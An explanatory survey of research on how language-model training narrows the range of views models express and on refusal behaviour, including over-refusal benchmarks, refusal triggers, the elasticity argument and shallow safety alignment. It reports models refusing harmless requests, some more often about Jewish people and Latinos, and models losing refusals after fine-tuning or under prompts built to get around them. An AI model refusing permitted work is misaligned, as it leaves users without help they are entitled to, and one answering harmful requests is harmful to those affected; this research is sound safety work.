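*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) tested models on 15 Pew Research Center polls, each with about 100 multiple-choice questions and typically thousands of US respondents. It compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it, both in the US as a whole and in each of 60 demographic groups. Models often put more than 99% of the probability on the dominant opinion, according to the summary in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024). If 60% of the public agrees with a statement, such a model gives the answers of the other 40% less than 1% of its probability. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

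In the same year Durmus and colleagues compared countries in a similar way. When they asked a model to take a country's perspective, its answers moved towards that country's survey results, though sometimes by relying on stereotypes. Badhe and colleagues conclude from this early work that models favoured the views of Western, educated and wealthy populations, especially after training on human feedback. They also describe gaps in knowledge, which reflect the same frequency effect that limits recall of other facts. On one benchmark, models ranked US holidays accurately by popularity but did much worse on celebrations from regions with less presence online, such as Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

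People rarely put multiple-choice questions to a chatbot, so later studies have mostly sampled ordinary written answers.

### Whose claims models repeat

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models to write about 155 topics, most of them historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and the researchers grouped claims that had the same meaning. They then computed

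effective number of claims = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the proportion of claims that fall into group i. Four equally common claims give a value of 4. If one claim makes up 97% of the total and three others make up 1% each, the value is about 1.2.

This number has risen since 2022 in every model family the researchers tested except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average, 2,621 per topic, but the top 40 Google results for the same topics scored at least 3,110. Models also made more varied claims when they had web pages to draw on.

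Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. In the statistical comparison, small models scored 219 higher than medium-sized ones and large models scored 186 lower, against a baseline of about 910. Larger models retain more rare facts, so they should make more varied claims if storage determined variety. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and therefore repeat the same content. Another possible reason is that small models make more mistakes, which raise their scores because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones.

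For eight countries, the team also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia pages in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English pages significantly more than the local ones for five countries, and the reverse was true for none. This result covers only the models' default answers in English. Prompts in Russian or Hindi might produce claims closer to the local pages.

### One dominant answer and a long tail

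Wright and colleagues measured variety within each model, and Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also compared models with each other. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as a request for a motto, and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured how closely the vectors aligned, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

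Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers need a better comparison. For scale, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, so some uniformity remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

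Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. The critics also read 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and found that 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving. The answers contained 144 different comparisons in all. In a new sample from 15 more recent models, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. When models had to give just one, they almost always used one from a much shorter list.

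Neither study has a human baseline, so we don't know whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. People might also favour the river, which is among the oldest human metaphors for time. The study covers metaphors rather than opinions, but minority views could follow the same pattern, with one answer dominating and many others surviving at very low frequency.

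### How preference training enlarges a majority

Preference training can produce this pattern from a much more even starting point. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give each answer y a score r(y) that explains the raters' choices. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes

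P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If raters prefer view A 70% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Developers then tune the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started. Let π_ref be the reference policy, meaning the probabilities that the model gave to possible answers before this stage, and π the tuned policy. Training searches for the π that maximizes

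average reward − β × D(π ‖ π_ref),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. Moving a little probability from one answer to another changes this total by the difference between their values of

r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

At the optimum no such move can help, so this quantity must be equal for all answers. Solving for π(y) gives

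π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

Suppose the reference policy expresses view A 80% of the time and view B 20%, so the starting odds of A against B are 4 to 1. Tuning multiplies those odds by exp(0.85/β).

| β | Odds of A to B | Default share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 4 : 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 9.3 : 1 | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 22 : 1 | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 19,000 : 1 | 0.005% |

Thirty percent of the raters' choices favoured B, but at β = 0.1 the model expresses B in only about one in 19,000 answers. A small β mostly amplifies the raters' majority preference, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. If 70% of the choices had favoured B, the model would express B about 1,200 times as often as the alternative.

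The sampling cut-off that can hide a rare fact can also remove view B's remaining probability. In the Artificial Hivemind experiments, the cut-off was 90% of the probability, and at β = 1 view A alone has 90.3%. If the first token determines which view the answer takes, a system with that cut-off will never express B.

These results assume ideal training. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the model closer to its starting point. Raters also judge whole answers, so clarity or politeness may matter more to them than the opinion.

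### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues argue that the reference policy biases the result even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. With β = 1, the example above would have given exactly 70:30 from an even starting split, but it gave 90:10 because the model started at 80:20. If the reference policy gives a view almost no probability, a moderate reward still leaves it with almost none. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse.

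Xiao and colleagues looked for such starting points in Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B by generating two answers to each prompt. The reference policy usually gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. This doesn't show that the models' opinions were equally lopsided. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a long answer is almost always less probable than a short one, because its probability is the product of more token probabilities. A view's default share is also the total probability of every way of wording it, which comparing two answers can't measure.

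Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability. Training then maximizes the average of r(y) − ln π(y), and the same reasoning as before gives π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). In the example, the model would split its answers 70:30 whatever split it started with. But without a reference policy the model also spreads probability over meaningless text, so the practical version gives the bonus only for answers that are reasonably likely under the reference policy.

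The researchers measured the gap between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's, where 0 means perfect agreement. The new method reduced this gap from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. But the models' outputs didn't necessarily become more varied. With Llama 2 at β = 0.1, output entropy was 0.82 to 0.90 under the new method and 0.92 under the standard one. Matching the reward model's preferences also reproduces the split among the raters, who may not resemble the people who use the model.

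### When raters disagree for a reason

When raters split 70:30 between two responses, the Bradley-Terry model treats the disagreement as noise around a single scale of quality. The 30% may instead be people in a different situation. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call information about their situation hidden context, because it affects the ratings but the reward model never receives it.

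In one example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers prefer other advice to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but hurts the students who badly need the grant.

Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and gain 1 point each from essay tips, while the other 20% gain 10 points each from hearing about the grant. Averaged over all customers, the grant information is worth 2 points and the tips 0.8. But a comparison records only which answer a person chose, not how much it mattered to them, so the tips win 80% of comparisons and get the higher reward.

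Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens in general. With enough data, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. Borda count is also a voting rule, and voters can manipulate it by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last. Raters who want to influence a model have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

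Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, where a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The predicted ranges revealed the conflict, even though the model was not told which criterion each rater had used. When they then penalized answers with wide ranges, the reward model favoured far fewer harmful answers to prompts designed to get around refusals. Applied to opinions, the same penalty would lower the score of any view that people disagree about, so a developer still has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

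Current reward models may also be least accurate on answers that people disagree about, which is where accuracy matters most for minority views. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent ratings for each example in part of their study. Reward models tracked the human ratings less well when individual tastes differed, even for answers of similar overall quality.

### A preference for typical answers

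Raters can enlarge a majority even if they have no opinion on the subject. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour text that sounds familiar, and they model the reward as

r(y) = true quality + α × ln π_ref(y),

where α measures the strength of this typicality bias. Substituting it into the earlier solution gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

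Suppose two views are equally good and start at 80:20, or 4 to 1. If α = 0.5 and β = 1, the odds become 4^1.5, or 8 to 1. If β is 0.1 instead, they become 4^6, or about 4,100 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias with 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset. Raters had given both answers in each pair the same score for correctness, but they gave higher helpfulness scores to answers that were more probable under a base model, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. These values use the dataset's rating scale and the average probability per token, so they can't directly replace the 0.5 above. Some of the effect may be a reasonable preference for clear writing, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that such effects persist as developers collect more preference data.

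### Other stages that narrow the output

Zhang and colleagues also measured how post-training changed the diversity of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model's answers when it was asked to continue poems. They defined diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between answers, expressed as a percentage. The base model scored 45.4%. Fine-tuning on example answers reduced this to 20.8%, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on raters' choices without a separate reward model, reduced it to 10.8%. About 70% of the loss therefore occurred before the model learned from any preferences. Some of that loss may be welcome, because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions and its varied answers can include irrelevant ones.

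Fine-tuning on examples does not always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' outputs were more varied than the data they were meant to imitate, and that fine-tuning could bring diversity closer to the target whether it started too high or too low.

Rewards can narrow a model's output even when they don't depend on human preferences. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model whose last training stage rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. They counted a competition problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. After 2,400 steps of this training, the model solved more problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256.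 It became more reliable at finding solutions it already found often, and lost some that it found rarely.

The formula for the ideal policy doesn't predict that loss. If every correct solution earns the same reward, the ideal policy makes correct solutions more probable on every problem and keeps their relative proportions. But real training can reward only the solutions that the model happens to produce. If a correct solution never comes up, updates from other solutions can make it even rarer. The same could happen to an unusual opinion that raters would have liked, though the experiment tested only mathematics.

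Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples and DPO spread the model's internal activations over more directions. Zhang and colleagues saw output diversity fall in those same two stages, though in a larger model and on poems. A model can therefore represent more distinctions internally while expressing fewer of them, so the answers missing from its output may still be represented inside it.

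### Can prompting recover the missing views?

If a different prompt brings a view back, training had suppressed it, not erased it. Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling, a technique that asks for several answers in one response, along with the probability of each. After DPO, the Tulu model's diversity on poems was about 30% with this prompt, which is two-thirds of the base model's diversity. With an ordinary prompt, it was less than a quarter of the base model's. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to name US states with probabilities, and its list closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. When asked for one state at a time, models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

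Asking for probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking only for all the answers worked about as well. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked for all of them and 87% when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92% without probabilities and 94% with them.

Schaeffer and colleagues got a more mixed result from changing only the prompt's wording, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Among the answers that a labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

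Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, offer a way to separate suppressed content from missing content. They call the variety in a model's ordinary answers accessible diversity. They estimate latent diversity by repeatedly asking for an answer that differs from all the previous ones. If accessible diversity is low but latent diversity is high, the model can produce alternatives but usually doesn't. If both are low, the model may never have learned the alternatives, or the probing may be too weak to elicit them.

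When asked for a story about a well-known chemist or member of another profession, models named between 1.9 and 4 different valid people in ten answers. In the most extreme case, accessible diversity was only 1% of latent diversity. However, probing had limits, as about 22% of requests for another person failed to produce a new valid name, mostly because the model repeated someone it had been told to exclude. Some models also gave many invalid names (71% for Qwen 2.5).

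Invalid answers would be harder to catch for opinions than for facts. Anyone can check whether a chemist existed, but a model asked for a minority view might produce a caricature that sounds plausible to outsiders. A proper test would compare the recovered view with what people who hold it say, as the early survey studies did. In the nearest recent equivalent, Zhang and colleagues had models play people being persuaded to give to charity. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations matched the real distribution more closely, and the simulated people resisted or changed their minds more often. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model the researchers had fine-tuned on real conversations.

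Most of this evidence points to suppression, but it comes largely from poems, state names and famous people, which are common in training data. A norm that only a few documents describe may fall below the model's threshold frequency, in which case no prompt can recover it. Even when the right prompt would recover a view, people who don't know the view exists won't ask for it.

### What share should a minority view have?

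Developers can also try to preserve variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods, including Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many different valid answers to the same request, and DivPO, which selects preference data so that rare, high-quality answers survive. Like the matching method of Xiao and colleagues, these methods require developers to decide which answers should be preserved and how often they should appear.

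One option is proportional representation, in which a model expresses each view about as often as people hold it. Xiao and colleagues illustrate its practical value with a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers divide 90:10 or 20:80, and a model that always names the favourite hides the proportions. Anyone who uses a model to simulate a survey needs the same information. Kirsten and colleagues draw on the philosophy of science to argue that communities that agree too quickly can settle on an inferior theory, and that people with a different starting point can notice errors everyone else shares. Opposition to slavery was once a minority norm in many societies, so a view's lack of support is weak evidence that it is wrong.

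Proportional answers suit simulation better than advice. If a fifth of people think charging interest is wrong, a proportional model would tell one user in five, chosen at random, not to charge a brother interest. On factual questions, it would repeat common errors as often as people believe them. Some minority norms also permit harm to others, such as the belief that a family may punish a daughter for refusing a marriage. A model that recommended this in even 1% of its answers about family conflict would endanger people who never agreed to the norm.

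The word "proportional" also doesn't specify which population to count. The weight given to the prohibition on interest depends on whether the developer counts web pages, paid raters, the residents of one country or everyone in the world.

Much of the disagreement concerns default share. It is easier to argue that a model should know about minority norms, including harmful ones. A social worker may need an accurate account of a norm about forced marriage precisely because it is harmful. Speaking from a norm on request is also defensible in many cases, including that of the house buyer who wants to avoid interest, but a request to justify violence is different. When a question doesn't specify a viewpoint and reasonable people differ, a model can describe several views in one answer instead of choosing one at random or always leaving out minority views. This makes answers longer, and Kirsten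 and colleagues accept that people often need a short standard answer. Someone must also decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and raters drawn mostly from the majority may decide badly.

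## Do refusals and their rare exceptions survive training?

Developers train models to decline requests about killing people. A model can learn this as a coarse rule and decline any request that mentions killing, even a question about how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal. The common pattern replaces the exception, as it does with "smote". A model can also lose its refusals when a developer fine-tunes it on data unrelated to safety.

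Adding refusals to the training data can weaken the pressure to learn the exceptions. Suppose the data contain 1,000 requests with the word "kill", and the example answers decline 980 of them and help with 20. A model that has learned only these proportions needs about 141 bits to encode which requests get help, or 0.14 bits per request. If the developer adds another 980 harmful requests with refusals, the average falls to 0.08 bits. Ignoring the exceptions then adds less to the model's average loss.

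### How a few hundred examples teach refusal

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested how much safety data a model needs. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a question that someone had written to provoke a harmful reply with a safe answer from GPT-3.5, and most of the answers were refusals. Adding a few hundred of these examples, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer and barely changed their scores on standard benchmarks. With more safety examples, the models began to decline harmless requests such as "How can I kill weeds?"

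Models learn to refuse easily even when refusals are rare in the fine-tuning data, probably because hundreds of examples share one response. The exceptions, harmless requests that sound dangerous, don't share a response, so learning that a question about killing weeds is harmless doesn't teach a model that "Where can I shoot a photo?" is harmless too.

That question comes from XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. Bianchi and colleagues used an early version. The test pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, so a model does well on both only if it can tell them apart. Later tests are larger or more detailed. OR-Bench collects harmless requests that look unsafe. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced XSB, which marks the words in each prompt that tend to trigger refusals, and MS-XSB, which uses multi-turn conversations.

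Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 open models on OR-Bench, XSTest and two other tests, with language models judging the answers. These are some of the OR-Bench results:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
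| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two kinds of error were almost uncorrelated across the 21 models (r = −0.03). Qwen 2.5 7B kept both the rule and nearly all the exceptions, so limited capacity doesn't explain why other models of about the same size lost them. Refusal rates were also fairly stable across generations and sizes within a model family, which suggests that post-training choices matter more than capacity. On XSTest, Llama 3 8B refused 4.2% of harmless prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.4%. These models all predate the leading ones of late 2026, so the scores don't show how often current systems refuse. The two judges agreed well about refusals but much less about which answers were harmful.

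Over-refusal also affects some groups of people more than others. On a test built around hate speech, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of all harmless prompts, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Llama 3 8B declined to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud of being Jewish. If a minority appears in safety data mostly in hostile requests, a model may learn to treat the group's name as a sign that a request is harmful.

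### Why the exceptions disappear

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such cues refusal triggers. A harmful request contains harmless wording as well as harmful content, and training links the refusal to both. For instance, Bianchi and colleagues rewrote their questions as instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." A model trained on many of these could learn to associate "Write a step-by-step guide" with refusing. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the source of the Python example, adds that strengthening safety training so that a model refuses more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones that resemble them.

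The form of the example answers also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They kept the requests the same and changed only the answers, which originally opened with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave reasons. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, and its last column covers two sets of harmful requests.

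| Answers in the safety examples | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3%, 2% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 2%, 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2%, 6% |

The model answered 80% of the harmless prompts when the reasons named the specific act, such as counterfeiting money, and 66% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior". Mistral 7B followed the same pattern. However, the models trained on reasons alone answered slightly more of the harmful requests.

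A likely explanation is that the stock sentence is the same for every harmful request, so a model can predict it from any word those requests share. To predict a reason that mentions counterfeiting, the model has to represent what the request is about. This extra detail in the answer helps it distinguish blowing up a balloon from blowing up a house. In this experiment, a model with the same capacity and number of safety examples kept many more exceptions because the answers carried more information about them.

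### The elasticity argument

A model that has learned to refuse may stop refusing after further training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to elasticity, a proposed tendency of fine-tuned models to return towards their pretraining behaviour when trained further. They divide elasticity into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that the further alignment training has moved a model, the faster it returns when trained in the opposite direction.

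Their theory treats a model as a compressor of several datasets at once. D₁ is a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, and D₂ is a small one, such as the alignment examples. The possible answers form a branching tree of tokens, and each branch has a weight equal to its frequency. A model can hold only the top layers of the tree, and a larger model holds more of them. For the combined data, the weights are averages in proportion to dataset size:

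p(answer) = (|D₁| × p₁ + |D₂| × p₂) / (|D₁| + |D₂|).

Ji and colleagues then add a third dataset, D₃, that is much smaller than D₂, and calculate how well the model still compresses the first two. Let k be |D₁|/|D₂| and let l be |D₃|/|D₂|. According to their Theorem 3.2, when k is large and l is small,

change in fit to D₂ per unit of l ≈ constant × k × change in fit to D₁ per unit of l.

They interpret both changes as losses. Under that interpretation, if the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

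They compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, both springs carry the same force, and the less stiff one stretches further. Dataset size takes the place of stiffness, and the change in the model's distance from a dataset takes the place of stretching:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔD(P_model ‖ P_Dᵢ).

The large pretraining dataset acts as the stiff spring, so it barely stretches, while the alignment data take up nearly all of the change.

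### Checking the theorem

A small example supports the ratio but not the claim that both fits worsen. Suppose the pretraining data contain 100,000 replies to some dangerous request, 10% of which decline, and the alignment data contain 1,000 replies, all of which decline. The refusal rate in the joint fit is then 11,000 out of 101,000, or 10.89%. If a developer adds 100 replies that all comply, the rate falls to 10.88%. Each alignment reply then takes about 0.0014 more bits to encode, while the average pretraining reply takes about 0.000014 fewer. The alignment fit worsens and the pretraining fit improves, by amounts that differ by a factor of about 100, the ratio of the dataset sizes.

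The opposite signs follow from the assumption that the model fits the data optimally. Before the new data are added, the joint fit already gives D₁ and D₂ the shortest possible total code. Near that minimum, a small change leaves the total almost unchanged, so a loss on one dataset has to match a gain on the other. New answers that appear in neither dataset are an exception because they lengthen both codes. The dataset sizes therefore set the ratio, but the content of the new data determines which dataset loses. If the 100 new replies had been refusals, the fit to the alignment data would have improved.

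The published proof derives the same sign for two changes because it drops a term as large as the difference it calculates. The paper also defines its normalized compression rate so that a higher value means a shorter code, but then describes a higher value as worse compression. The argument can be repaired for new data that conflict with the alignment examples, but it doesn't show that arbitrary new data must erode what the model learned from them.

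The theory also leaves out the order of training. In the example, the model fitted to pretraining and alignment data together declines about one dangerous request in nine, whereas well-aligned models decline nearly all of them. One reason is that developers train on the alignment data last, when no pretraining text is present to counteract it. Chat formatting also helps a model distinguish requests from web pages. The theorem also omits the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

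*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives experimental evidence that the pretraining curriculum affects how easily misaligned behaviour can be elicited after fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained models under either a balanced or an imbalanced curriculum, and the two groups produced similar levels of misaligned output. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on aligned examples alone. Ordinary outputs from both groups were almost never misaligned after this, but prompts designed to elicit misaligned completions succeeded much less often on the models from the imbalanced curriculum.

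Finally, the theorem assumes that the datasets are independent and that the weights of their answers follow Pareto distributions (a family of long-tailed curves) with the same parameters. Ji and colleagues call this choice of distribution their main theoretical limitation. Independence is also doubtful, since alignment answers consist mostly of ordinary English that the model learned in pretraining, and later fine-tuning data often resemble the alignment data in format.

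### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues' experiments don't depend on the proof. To test resistance, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on one dataset and saved a copy, called a checkpoint, after each third of the data. They then collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. Training an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers moves it forwards, further from its pretraining behaviour, and training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers moves it backwards.

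The training loss was lower backwards than forwards in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. For Llama 2 7B and Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the loss between the first two checkpoints was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

Ji and colleagues conclude that models return more easily than they advance. But a loss of this kind has two parts:

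loss = unpredictability of the target answers + divergence between the model and the target.

Suppose the unpredictability is 0.14 for the earlier checkpoint's answers and 0.18 for the later one's, and the divergence is 0.02 in both directions. The losses would then be 0.16 and 0.20, close to the Llama 2 result, even though neither direction was harder to learn. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would test this explanation, but the published comparison doesn't do this.

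To test rebound, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but their positivity scores fell faster once the negative training began. The decline later slowed. The same pattern appeared with safe and unsafe conversations, and with film reviews when the negative training came first.

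The effect grew with size in Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and it also appeared in a model with 72 billion. It also grew with pretraining when Ji and colleagues compared versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The later versions lost their fine-tuned behaviour faster at first, and the loss then levelled off more.

These results are consistent with elasticity, but they also have simpler explanations. A model that starts with a higher score can drop further, and a more capable model may learn any new behaviour from fewer examples. Since the second dataset taught the opposite of the first, a quick reversal could come from the new data rather than from a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour. Training on unrelated data is a better test because such data don't directly teach the model to reverse.

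### Are refusals only a few tokens deep?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave a different explanation for fragile refusals in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins. On a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had already taught it how to continue from such an opening, so refusal training needed to add little more than the opening itself.

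Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token predictions of aligned and pretrained models along the text of harmful answers. The predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that, probably because standard training includes almost no examples of a model starting a harmful answer and then stopping. People who write example answers don't begin to help and then decline halfway through. Rewards can correct only what a model produces, and a model that always declines at the start never produces a partial harmful answer.

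If refusal depends mostly on the opening tokens of a response, protecting those tokens should also protect the refusal during later training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models on three ordinary tasks. In one version, they penalised changes to the model's predictions, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered.

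| Model and task | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | First five tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, summarizing chats | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2, database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2, school maths | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 1.1, summarizing chats | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 1.1, database queries | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 1.1, school maths | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Llama 2 lost refusals on two of the tasks, and protecting the opening tokens prevented most of the loss. With this protection, the model still learned the tasks nearly as well, except that its maths accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. This supports the shallow account, although the weak penalty on later tokens may have contributed. Gemma 1.1 barely lost any refusals, even though its pretraining data must also have been far larger than its alignment data. We therefore can't predict how many refusals a model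 will lose from the ratio of dataset sizes.

Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on examples that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal. This made its predictions differ from the pretrained model's at later positions as well, and the model lost fewer refusals during later ordinary fine-tuning.

Newer work has narrowed the claim that safety training is shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training that way, but trained models to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. This training changed models most around the decision instead of in the first few tokens, so shallowness depends on the training method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally begin an assistant's turn into partly written answers and measured the model's internal activations there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as they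 got longer. Even well past the opening, a model may therefore represent an answer as harmful and still continue it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful data changes these internal representations as well as the opening words.

### Does further training lead back to pretraining?

Elasticity and shallow refusals could both occur, because elasticity concerns the direction in which a model moves and shallowness concerns where in an answer it changes. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the direction in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* by fine-tuning aligned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 3.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 9.8% after training on a random fifth of the data, and 4.9% after training on a fifth that the researchers chose because each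 example called for only a moderate change to the model.

Bach and colleagues also measured how far each model's predictions were from those of the pretrained and the original aligned model. The models that lost the most refusals ended closest to the pretrained model and furthest from the aligned one, as elasticity predicts. But they went only part of the way back. After training on the random fifth, Llama was still closer to the aligned model (a divergence of 0.11) than to the pretrained one (0.55). The evidence from the parameters was weaker still. In the last layer, the updates from the most disruptive examples pointed somewhat more towards the pretrained model (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41), but there was no such effect in the middle layers.

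Much of the change may also be stylistic. The most disruptive examples were mainly tasks with very short answers, while aligned models tend to write long ones. Training a model to be brief could make its predictions more like a pretrained model's and, as a side effect, make its usual refusal openings less likely.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a mechanism that needs no pull from the pretraining data. Each fine-tuning step raises the score of the token in the new data and lowers the scores of all tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. A refusal opening that the model strongly prefers, and that never occurs in the new data, therefore falls the most. In the simplest case, with one token and no interaction between tokens, the change in the refusal rate R is proportional to

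R(1 − R) × [push from the new data − R × C_r + (1 − R) × C_h].

C_r measures how concentrated the refusals are by summing the squared probabilities of their opening tokens. It equals 1 if all refusals open the same way and 0.1 if they use ten openings equally often. C_h is the same measure for answers that comply. If R is 0.9, C_h is 0.1 and the new data adds no push, the bracket is −0.89 when refusals have one opening and −0.08 when they have ten. The varied refusals should therefore erode about eleven times more slowly.

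Huang, Chen and Dong trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to decline the same harmful requests with four different sets of answers. One repeated a single sentence, another drew on ten stock sentences, a third used answers written by a language model, and the last rewrote those answers in ten styles. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a dataset with no particular connection to safety. At the same level of safety, models trained on narrower answers lost it faster. The more varied answers had also made the models safer before this fine-tuning.

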